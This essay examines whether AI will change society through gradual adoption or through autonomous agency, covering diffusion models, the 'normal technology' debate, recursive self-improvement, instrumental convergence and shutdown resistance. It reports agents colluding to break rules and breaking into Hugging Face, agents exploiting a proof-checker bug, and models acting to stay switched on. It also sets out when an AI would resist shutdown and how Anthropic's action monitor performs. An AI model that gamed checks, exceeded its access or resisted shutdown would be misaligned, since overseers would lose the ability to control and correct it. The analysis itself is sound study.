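| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

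Each reviewer is consistent, but the majority views contradict the panel's rule. If the panel applies the rule to the majority's first two answers, it will approve a drug that two of its three members would reject. To be consistent, a group sometimes has to take a position that most of its members don't hold. In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, List and Pettit treat this independence from the members' attitudes as part of what makes a group an agent in its own right.

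Drexler is right that capable services needn't combine into one agent, but his arguments don't show that they won't. A group agent doesn't have to maximise the sum of its members' utilities, and it can contain rivals, as companies do when departments compete for funding. The fact that clients can choose which service to talk to doesn't matter much either, since anyone can telephone a particular department of a company. Drexler accepts that people could combine services into an agent, and calls the unintended emergence of troublesome agents a real concern.

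Whether a collection of services is an agent depends on how it is organised. Services that customers call separately, with no shared memory or purpose, probably aren't an agent. A drug programme probably is one if it has a lasting aim, keeps a shared record of its conclusions, and uses both to assign work. Miehling and colleagues argue that such a system might even reason about causes when its members can't. One service could propose changing a dose, another could change it, and a third could record what happened. The system could then learn the drug's effect even though no single service understood it.

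Drexler thinks developers can prevent services from colluding, partly because a fixed function can't negotiate. Language models are less fixed in this sense because they respond to each other's messages. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face helped one another break the rules without anyone organising it.

But some agents in a group can object when others cheat. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Paglieri and colleagues had agents prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied it. Some of the remaining agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Paglieri and colleagues think the objectors could have contained the cheating if they had been able to punish it or reach the experimenters. This supports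 Drexler's idea of having services check each other, provided that people give the checkers some authority and listen to them.

### When other people build agents

Even a perfectly safe oracle doesn't stop somebody else from building an agent, and it might help them, since a comprehensive range of services would include designing agents. Drexler accepts this, but expects very capable services to exist before very capable general agents do. An agent that could outwit today's institutions might have little advantage in a world where everyone already had expert advice and strong defences. He imagines teams of services competing to design attacks and defences. Defenders would then deploy the defences with far greater resources than any attacker had, and continue surveillance for physical threats.

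This depends on defenders having time to prepare before the agents arrive, and on governments agreeing on who runs the surveillance. That order of events is already uncertain, because by 2026 companies were selling agents built on general models, while comprehensive services of the kind Drexler described did not yet exist.

Genewein and colleagues accept that an AI could, in theory, have superhuman abilities without being an agent. They still expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents, mainly because human oversight is slow and expensive and there is pressure to reduce it. This is a judgement, and they don't give a probability. As a guide, they measure intelligence by an agent's average performance across all computable tasks. This may make agency seem more central to ability than it is, though they say they don't apply the measure literally.

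Their prediction is about which systems will have the most influence, so it could be true even if non-agentic AI is also transformative. Oracles and services could transform medicine, for example, and autonomous agents could later have even larger effects. To keep such agents out, people would have to go on choosing less autonomous designs after more autonomous ones became available.

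## Transformation through adoption

If AI transforms society through adoption, the change will come from millions of human decisions. For example, a shop manager might try a forecasting program, a hospital might buy a system that writes up doctors' notes, and a ministry might change its rules on who may sign off a diagnosis.

Electricity and computers changed society through adoption. Economists call them general-purpose technologies because almost every industry can use them. Somebody invents a method, companies turn it into products, and people start using them for work they already do. The biggest gains usually come last, after firms have reorganised the work and governments have changed the rules.

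### How factories took up electricity

In the 1980s, economists were puzzled that productivity grew slowly while computers spread quickly. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, answered with the history of the dynamo, a machine that turns motion into electric current. Thomas Edison invented his light bulb in 1879 and opened a central generating station in New York in 1882. But according to *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, only 3% of homes had electric lighting in 1900, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factories' mechanical power. By David's account, both shares reached half roughly two decades later.

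A coat factory in 1890 might have had one steam engine, which turned a long shaft under the ceiling. Belts ran from the shaft to each sewing machine, so the whole shaft had to turn even when only one machine was in use. An owner who replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft saved little. The larger savings came from giving each machine its own motor. The owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, put them in a lighter single-storey building, and repair one without stopping the rest.

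That usually meant building a new factory, and owners had little reason to scrap an old one that still worked. They also had to learn how to run the new kind. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor add that the new layouts gave workers more autonomy, so firms had to change whom they hired and how they trained them. Productivity growth in American manufacturing jumped in the 1920s, about forty years after Edison's station opened. David found that growth in electric motor capacity could statistically account for about half of the jump.

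One case can't establish how long AI will take, and David (1989) warned that the analogy between computers and dynamos has many limits if taken literally. A factory had to wait for generating stations and cables, whereas a retailer can already open an AI system in a web browser. But the retailer still has to work out what its buyers, warehouse staff and accountants should do differently. A later paper, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, defends the dynamo comparison against sceptics. It argues that several supposedly competing explanations of the computer puzzle can all be true at once, including the time people need to learn and to develop supporting inventions.

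### The Bass model

In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed a simple equation for how a new product spreads:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

- F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far. It runs from 0 to 1.
- dF/dt is how fast that share is growing, here per year.
- 1 − F is the share of eventual adopters who haven't adopted yet.
- p is the coefficient of innovation. It measures how readily people adopt on their own initiative, however few others have.
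- q is the coefficient of imitation. It measures how much more readily they adopt as others do.

Typical values are p = 0.03 and q = 0.38. Suppose 1,000 retailers will eventually buy a program that orders coats. At first, 30 buy it per year (0.03 × 1,000). Once 200 have it, about 85 buy it per year, because the remaining 800 now buy at a yearly rate of 10.6% (0.03 + 0.38 × 0.2). Sales peak just before half the retailers have bought the program, then fall because fewer are left to buy it.

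The time until half have adopted is ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q), which is about 6.6 years with these values. Adoption reaches 4% after one year, 33% after five and 81% after ten. Going from 5% to 50% takes about five years. Factory motors took about twenty years to make the same rise, although their figure is a share of mechanical power rather than of factories.

Adoption patterns vary a good deal between products. In *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990) compared 213 applications of diffusion models and related the models' parameters to the type of innovation, the country and the estimation method.

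The basic model treats p and q as fixed, but AI systems become cheaper and better each year. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026) reviews extensions that add prices, successive product generations and random variation, and models that start from individual adopters instead of the whole market.

The model also assumes that the number of eventual adopters is fixed, and estimates of that number from early data are likely to be too low. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* examined how the estimates for twelve innovations changed as later observations were added. On average, when the number of adopters observed so far rose by 10%, the estimated size of the market rose by about 5%, p rose by 15% and q fell by 10%.

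Finally, F counts each adopter once, so a retailer that asks a chatbot to polish one email counts as much as one that has rebuilt its whole business around AI. For factories, the model can show when owners bought a motor but not when they got rid of the shaft, which is what the gains depended on.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis extends this history to AI. It goes roughly like this:

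1. AI affects society when people deploy it, rather than when its abilities improve in a laboratory.
2. Several stages separate an improvement in ability from an effect on society, and each has its own speed limit.
3. Most of these limits lie outside the AI system, so making the system more capable doesn't remove them.
4. The transformation will therefore take decades, even if AI methods improve very quickly.
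5. Capability is different from power, and people can control how much power AI systems get.
6. So people and institutions will determine the future of AI, and AI is not an agent in determining it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives an example, a measure and some speed limits for each stage. The table lists these alongside the corresponding stages of factory electrification.

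| Stage | Factories | AI | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | The dynamo and the motor | Language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | Motors that a factory could buy | An AI code editor | Trials of whether professionals work better with it | The gap between being able to do a task and doing it reliably |
| Early adoption | A motor turning the old shaft | Individuals making simple apps | Surveys | Learning how to use it, and safety |
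| Adaptation | Factories designed around small motors | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms |

One of their examples of the gap between methods and products is a tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting sepsis from the treatment for sepsis.

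Learning from experience can be slow outside a laboratory. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by driving, collecting data and driving again, but this took over two decades because companies couldn't let an unreliable car drive millions of miles among pedestrians. Some of the knowledge an AI system would need also isn't written down. For example, a coat retailer's buyer may know which factory always delivers a week later than promised, and an AI system might have to learn such details separately at every firm.

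A system that does a task well may not replace the people who do that task. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters still expect the profession to grow for decades, and suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks.

The fifth step matters most for the choice between the two routes. Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely, but think people can stop capable systems from acquiring enough power to cause a catastrophe. For example, a system might be able to plan every coat shipment in Britain, but it can't move any lorries until someone gives it a budget and a login.

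Narayanan and Kapoor also think that firms will hand over power gradually. In their example, someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it an important job. This argument works well for faults that appear in small tasks, but less well for a system that behaves properly only while it has little power. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that possibility as an engineering problem to work on during development and deployment. The distinction between capability and power is also less clear for an ability like hacking, because a system that is good enough at it can get access that nobody gave it.

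The sixth step is compatible with AI systems that plan and pursue goals, so evidence that they plan doesn't refute the thesis. A retailer's ordering system could plan for months and adapt to every setback, and the thesis would still hold if the retailer decided whether to use the system and could stop it.

### AI as a social technology

Another account of adoption focuses less on firms' productivity than on how AI changes the way people share information. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models to print, markets and bureaucracies, and argues that it is a mistake to think of the models primarily as intelligent agents.

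A market price summarises a huge amount of information. When the price of wool rises, a coat maker can respond without knowing about a drought in Australia. Government statistics and election results are also summaries, and like prices they leave things out. Farrell and colleagues argue that a language model summarises written culture in a similar way. A person who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is drawing on what thousands of earlier applicants wrote and on the judgement of the workers who rated the model's answers. The chatbot can seem like a character and still pass on information, as invented characters have long done. Farrell and colleagues mention Peter Rabbit as one of its predecessors.

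Technologies of this kind can transform a society without having goals. Advances in printing in the 18th century helped new ideas spread quickly and played an important part in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution. A summary can also do harm by leaving things out. Before 2008, central banks summarized the financial economy with a few variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the trouble was building.

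Large models are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, so they may make culture more uniform. For example, if ten thousand retailers ask the same model which coats will sell next winter, they may all order similar coats, although none of them wanted shops to look alike. But Farrell and colleagues think people could design systems to bring out the variety of views in the data, perhaps by having different models debate each other. They expect the outcome to depend partly on politics, as it did with print and markets, where people had to fight for libel laws and deposit insurance.

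They acknowledge that an artificial system could one day be an agent in the way people are, by building new models of the world and designing new goals, but they deny that making current models larger will achieve this. Their description fits a chatbot of early 2025 better than a coding agent of 2026. But a model can be both an agent and a social technology, just as a company plans and pursues goals and also organises what its employees know. So the social effects could occur whether or not the models are agents.

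In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell contrasts this view with both sides of the usual debate. He thinks Narayanan and Kapoor, as computer scientists, offer few specific arguments about the social consequences. He also argues that adoption is slow partly because of political struggles over which changes should happen and who should benefit. He draws on a 2010 essay in which Shalizi, one of his co-authors, argued that the "Singularity", a sudden transformation that some people expect from superhuman machines, had already happened in the industrial revolution. Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies have a drive to expand, and chose the word "drive" because "purpose" would make them sound too human. If that is right, markets and bureaucracies could rearrange people's lives as AI is adopted, without any person planning it or any AI agent causing it.

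### Whether the boldest adopters set the pace

In 2025, the blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander and his colleagues replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Some of them had also written *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor look at the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but many doctors and legal professionals have started using AI without waiting for their institutions to decide. One study found that 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions, and in another, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

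Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that diffusion depends on how many people use a technology, for how long and for what, not merely on whether they have access to it. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but that included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even this use sensible, since an unreliable system can still help to catch errors.

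The guide also reports that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day, which is good evidence that access doesn't guarantee use. Usage rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to select a model automatically. A company can therefore sometimes change what hundreds of millions of people use by changing a default setting, which no factory owner could do with electric motors, but it can't reorganise their work as easily.

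AI Futures Project also doubts that the speed limits are fixed. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may only show how inefficiently those systems learned from data. That is a fair objection to generalizing from self-driving, but better learning doesn't remove every delay. A retailer learns only once a year how its winter coats sold, and a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes at least five years.

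The deeper disagreement is about who has to adopt AI before it transforms society. Alexander and his colleagues focus on AI companies, governments and militaries. An AI company can use a new model as soon as it is trained, without waiting for hospitals or retailers to adopt it. If each model helps build a better one, AI could become vastly more capable while most of the economy is still learning to use the first version. The group identifies this process, recursive self-improvement, as its key point of disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor.

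Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving a system's design can't overcome bottlenecks outside it. They mention air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens. This concession seems right, because the thesis depends on people having time to respond at each stage.

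*AI is Not Normal Technology*, the 2026 reply mentioned earlier, argues that slow adoption is evidence about the institutions adopting a technology, not about the technology itself. Earlier technologies helped people act on their thoughts, whereas AI can do some of the thinking. On this view, electricity may be the wrong comparison for AI, even if AI takes just as long to spread.

The same reply challenges Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. There is now stronger evidence on persuasion: *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This counts against the general idea behind the prediction, but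 perhaps not its exact wording, since Narayanan and Kapoor had already pointed out that people often give to charity willingly.

Some of the dispute is about the word "normal". In the 2026 interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Yascha Mounk told Narayanan that something on the scale of electricity still feels pretty abnormal. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer* also calls "normal" the wrong word if the view allows for steady progress over a few decades towards systems that can substitute for people in most of what they do. The guide says that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

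In September 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that their original essay had paid too little attention to safety risks that arise before wide deployment, while companies develop and test models. They also said they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity. They still think the framework holds, partly because the public learned about misbehaving agents and reacted strongly while the agents were far from able to cause serious harm.

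The admission affects the first step of their argument more than the others. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so the harm didn't depend on any customer deciding to use them. Slow adoption by hospitals and retailers can't prevent that kind of harm. But the admission leaves the economic argument mostly intact, because a model can escape from a test without changing how factories operate.

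### Adoption in late 2026

Surveys of individuals give the highest adoption figures. According to a study that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product. Personal computers reached only 20% in three years. But most people used AI so little that it accounted for 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. ChatGPT had 100 million users about two months after its launch in November 2022 and apparently only 200 million a year later. In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had 800 million weekly users.

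Firms have adopted AI more slowly. The US Census Bureau regularly asks American firms whether they use AI, and the share answering yes to the same question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026) and *AI and Employment*, a post from the same month by the economist Alex Tabarrok. Large companies are much more likely than the average firm to use AI, and many already use agents.

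Under the Bass model, we can learn little from two readings about how many firms will eventually use AI. Assuming typical values of p and q for these firms, the share using AI should have risen from 18% to about 24% in the eight months if every firm will eventually use it, and to about 21% if only 40% will. The actual figure was 22%, and a survey could easily be off by a point in either direction.

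The best evidence on the effects of adoption comes from software, where people took up AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. MIT Sloan reported their findings in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*.

Amdahl's law could explain much of the gap between code and releases. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work behind a release, and the rest is deciding what to build, testing it and fixing what breaks. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and nothing else changes, they can produce 30% more releases. AI in software firms would then be a bit like an electric motor turning the old shaft, with larger gains to come once firms reorganise the rest of the work. But the extra code may be less useful, or people may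 not want many more programs than they already have. In either case, reorganising wouldn't help much. The finding fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better tools don't quickly become economic gains, but it doesn't show whether the delay will last years or decades.

The adoption figures are even weaker evidence about which route the transformation will take, because they count decisions to use AI and not what the systems do afterwards. The Census Bureau would record a retailer as one firm that uses AI even if its ordering system started signing ten-year contracts that nobody had requested. The agency route is compatible with both fast and slow adoption. A system with its own goals could do more if firms had already connected it to their bank accounts, but it might also first cause trouble inside the company that built it. Learning more about the route would require asking firms what their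 systems may do without approval, and whether they had tried and failed to take those permissions back.

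## How agency would change the speed and direction of change

Agency could change how fast AI transforms society, where the change begins, who directs it and whether people can undo it. Some of these effects require only autonomy, as when an ordering system pursues a retailer's goal for months without asking for approval, while others require a system with goals of its own. People often confuse autonomy with having goals of one's own, and can then mistake evidence that agents are getting better at assigned tasks for evidence that they will take control of the companies that use them.

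### Speed

Electric motors took decades to transform factories, largely because owners had to rebuild around them. An AI agent might avoid much of this rebuilding by filling an existing job. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that companies would be able to use AI as a "drop-in remote worker". Companies that hire people already have job descriptions, email accounts, training manuals and managers who know how to delegate. If a retailer's coat buyer left, the retailer could give an agent her inbox, logins and budget. The agent could read ten years of her correspondence in an afternoon and place its first order that evening, perhaps without her suppliers noticing the change.

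An agent could also do some of the installation itself. If the retailer keeps its stock records in a 1990s database that staff are afraid to change, it would normally pay consultants to connect the database to anything new. An agent might write the connecting software overnight.

But giving an agent a retail buyer's old job may be like using an electric motor to turn a factory's old drive shaft, with the larger gains coming only once the firm is redesigned. A retailer with agents in every post might still keep the weekly meetings and quarterly budgets that suited people. Agents could at least help redesign the firm, which electric motors could not do.

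Suppose agents multiply both coefficients in the Bass model, p for innovation and q for imitation, by k. The equation becomes:

dF/dt = (kp + kqF)(1 − F) = k(p + qF)(1 − F)

At any given share of adopters, F, adoption now grows k times as fast, so it reaches every level in 1/k of the time. The formula for the time until half the firms have adopted gives the same result:

ln(2 + kq/kp) / (kp + kq) = (1/k) × ln(2 + q/p) / (p + q)

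With the typical values used earlier, half the retailers adopt within 6.6 years, or within 2.2 years if k is 3. If agents made it easier only to copy firms that had already adopted, only q would triple, and reaching half would take about 3.2 years.

This assumes that agents shorten every cause of delay by the same factor, which seems unlikely. A slightly more realistic version is:

T = D + B/k

- T is the time until half the firms have adopted.
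- D is the delay that agents don't shorten.
- B is the time that the rest of the process takes without agents, here 6.6 years.

If D is four years, tripling the speed of everything else cuts the total from 10.6 years to 6.2. Making everything else ten times as fast cuts it to 4.7, and no agent can get it below four. At least four kinds of delay could contribute to D.

| Delay | What an agent could speed up | What would still take time |
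|---|---|---|
| Law | Drafting applications and checking products against the rules | Legislatures vote, regulators consult the public, and courts hear appeals |
| Trust | Running trials and recording the reason for each decision | A retailer sees the results of only one winter a year |
| Physical work | Designing a warehouse and scheduling the builders | Builders pour concrete and wait for it to set |
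| Tacit knowledge | Reading everything that anyone wrote down | The buyer learned which factory is always late from years of phone calls |

The need for trust can delay work that is entirely digital. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, the company's main constraint became how fast people could review it.

An agent can bring all of these savings while pursuing an assigned goal. A system willing to use unapproved means could go faster still, because it wouldn't have to wait for permission. Whether it was pursuing the retailer's goal or its own, it might forge a licence instead of applying for one. It would still have to wait for the concrete to set.

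### Sequence

A new technology usually has its largest effects after customers adopt it. AI agents could have some large effects earlier, inside the companies that make them, because much of AI research consists of writing software and running experiments on computers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had reached the top of the benchmark fifteen months later. Using agents this way is still adoption, but a single company decides to do it, possibly before the public knows the model exists.

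Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an index of how much of the company's research and development AI performs. The index uses a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

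Claude doesn't decide what Anthropic will research, so "leads" can suggest more than it means here. The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work, and that no standard method exists for comparing companies. The index also doesn't measure speed. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude reduced that time to zero, the research as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74), unless AI also sped up the rest. Some of what Claude leads may also be work that nobody would otherwise have done.

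METR, the organisation that investigated the Hugging Face attack, studied the speed of Anthropic's AI development by examining internal data and interviewing staff over 11 weeks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models' abilities at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI. If both central figures are right, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. Most of the help came from AI working as an assistant, but METR saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon" (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its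 own development?*).

METR pointed out that its measure covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, staff said the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The most awkward caveat, stated in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help others go faster. That may be true, but everyone else has to rely on METR's judgement.

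The acceleration was hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi observes that someone looking only at released models could still argue that the pace hadn't changed, apart from one jump. The case for a faster trend depends on models that Anthropic had not released. METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

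### Whether the feedback sustains itself

If AI speeds up AI research, the resulting models might speed it up further. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when this process would keep accelerating without any more researchers or computer chips. Their model concerns algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given level of ability. In simplified notation, progress accelerates by itself if E is greater than 1:

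E = a + b × c

- a is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by 1%, leaving aside any help from AI. It is low if researchers have already found the easy ideas.
- b is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements rises when AI capability rises by 1%.
- c is the percentage by which AI capability rises when efficiency rises by 1%.

Suppose a is 0.3, b is 0.8 and c is 0.5, which makes E 0.7. Each time efficiency doubles, its growth rate falls by about 19%, so growth gradually slows toward zero even though AI is helping. If b rises to 1.8, E becomes 1.2, and each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%.

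Using rough public data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback between AI capabilities and AI research would sustain itself if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance, made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the actual gain has been around 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times for a 15% gain. The feedback therefore probably wasn't self-sustaining, but the gain per point had been rising, and they don't rule out that it will reach 15% soon.

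This is compatible with METR's finding that progress had doubled in speed, because companies are also adding researchers and chips. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different model. Feedback can start to amplify itself before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be rapid without this, so we can't tell from the pace alone whether feedback is amplifying itself.

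Even self-sustaining progress might not transform the economy quickly. Cunningham and colleagues describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets much better at optimising algorithms and other work that is easy to check, while its broader usefulness lags behind. They also expect progress to come in spurts. If software already uses half of a chip's potential, for example, AI can at most double its speed, and further progress then depends on something else.

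None of these models includes goals. A system that only answered researchers' questions could also speed up research, though an agent could probably contribute more because it doesn't need a person for each step. A system with goals of its own that helps to build its successor might also influence the successor's goals, possibly before the company has any customers for either system.

Anthropic's oversight of its agents therefore matters a great deal, and AI does most of it. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked each action before the agent could carry it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at about 50. We can't tell from these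 figures how many of the blocked actions were dangerous, or how many dangerous actions got through.

### Direction

When AI agents pursue assigned goals, the people who assign the goals direct the change, but fewer people may direct it than before. A chief executive who wants to mislead a regulator usually needs accountants and lawyers to go along with it, and any of them can refuse or report it. If agents do that work and reliably follow instructions, the chief executive can act almost alone. This could change who holds power in a society even if no AI system has a goal of its own.

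If some AI systems have their own goals, those goals would partly determine the direction of change. We don't know what the goals would be, but according to the instrumental convergence thesis, we can still predict some of what the systems would do. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources as means to many different goals. For example, a system that wanted every customer to be warm and one that wanted every shop to be empty could both use more money, and neither could do much toward its goal if someone switched it off. Carlsmith makes the argument about power, which he defines loosely as whatever helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of objectives. Because this makes power useful almost by definition, he has to show that particular things, such as money or computing power, would count as power for AI systems.

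In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow separates the claim that certain means are useful for most goals from the claim that a superintelligent system would pursue them. He gives examples in which even the first claim fails, using an ideally rational agent called Sia. If Sia's only goal is to end her existence, and she can do it now, she has no use for self-preservation. If she only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to acquire resources or improve her mind would delay the delivery. Gallow also imagines a button that changes Sia's goal when pressed. If she only wants to press that button, she can't do so without changing her goal.

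These examples show that such means don't serve every goal, but Bostrom claimed only that they serve a wide range of goals. The milk example is also less reassuring than it looks, because a developer would have to specify "as soon as possible" and could do so badly. For example, a system trained to deliver milk in the fewest ticks of a clock might stop the clock.

Gallow also argues more generally that if Sia's desires were picked at random, rationality would bias her somewhat towards choices that leave less to chance, preserve her desires and keep more options open later. He finds no such bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and thinks the result gives at best weak support for expecting a catastrophe.

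But developers don't pick goals at random. If they train a system to keep shops full through simulated years of strikes and storms, extra lorries are likely to help with any goal it acquires. Gallow seems right that we can't infer a desire for resources from rationality alone. We would also need to know what goals training tends to produce, and there is still little evidence on that.

### Reversibility

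People can struggle to give up a technology even when it does nothing to stop them. A retailer that replaced its buyers with AI agents five years ago can't just switch the agents off, because none of its remaining staff know how to buy stock. Agents with assigned goals could create a great deal of this dependence. But the retailer can still hire new buyers and accept a season of poor sales while they learn, and the agents won't interfere.

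An agent with its own goals might interfere with people's efforts to control it. Carlsmith contrasts nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it, with a superintelligent agent that would look for ways around them. *AGI isn't just a technology* similarly distinguishes a boiler that explodes from a system that plans to keep people from interfering with its projects. A sceptic replied in the comments that language models had no visible drive to change the world, but reacted to a prompt and then went silent again. This is less true of the agents of 2026, which can work for hours, but they may still stop when their task ends.

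Even a system with its own goal wouldn't always resist being shut down. If it cares only about results, it will resist when:

p × S + (1 − p) × L > C

- p is its chance of succeeding if it resists.
- S is how well its goal does if it resists and succeeds.
- L is how well its goal does if it resists and fails.
- C is how well its goal does if it complies.

Suppose a system facing replacement values successful resistance at 100 and failed resistance at 0. If it expects its replacement to do most of the same work, it might value compliance at 80, and it would resist only if its chance of success were above 80%. If it expects the replacement to undo its work, it might value compliance at 5, and a 6% chance would be enough. Either way, it has more reason to resist as it becomes more capable, because its chance of success rises. It might therefore comply for years while it is weak, and that would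 tell us little about what it would do later.

Resistance would also be harder to contain if many copies of one model acted alike. Copies have the same weights, so they would tend to make the same decision in the same situation. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more investment and better algorithms together multiply effective computing power by about ten each year. If that continued for ten years, people could run ten billion copies for each one they can run today.

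Suppose a thousand human buyers each have a 1% chance of defying their employers this winter. If they decide independently, about ten will, and the chance that 30 or more will is less than one in a million. A thousand identical copies of an AI buyer in identical situations might instead have a 99% chance that none defies anyone and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is ten in both cases, but firms can replace ten buyers quite easily and would struggle to replace a thousand at once. Real copies vary more than this, as OpenAI's did over the Hugging Face attack, because they receive different instructions and the same model can answer the same prompt differently. Similarity also has an advantage, since a developer that finds a fault in one copy can correct it in all of them.

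### The argument for the agency route

The argument that AI could transform society by the agency route goes roughly like this:

1. Some AI systems will have broad, lasting goals of their own.
2. Those goals will conflict with what people want.
3. The systems will be able to gain influence without permission.
4. They will gain it faster than institutions can respond.
5. So AI systems could transform society in ways that nobody chose.

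Carlsmith's argument is similar but ends in a worse outcome, the permanent disempowerment of humanity. In April 2021 he gave a 65% chance that, if his earlier premises held, some deployed systems would seek power in ways that did very large damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth. If that happened, he gave a 40% chance that the power-seeking would grow until humanity lost control for good. Together, these estimates give that outcome only a 26% chance, even granting that such systems exist and are hard to make safe. The argument above requires less, because AI systems could change society enormously without taking over.

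The first premise has the least direct evidence. Training on long tasks might produce broad goals, and some models have behaved as if they wanted to stay switched on. But the clearest evidence of persistence comes from models working on tasks that people assigned, and firms mostly want systems whose goals don't extend beyond those tasks.

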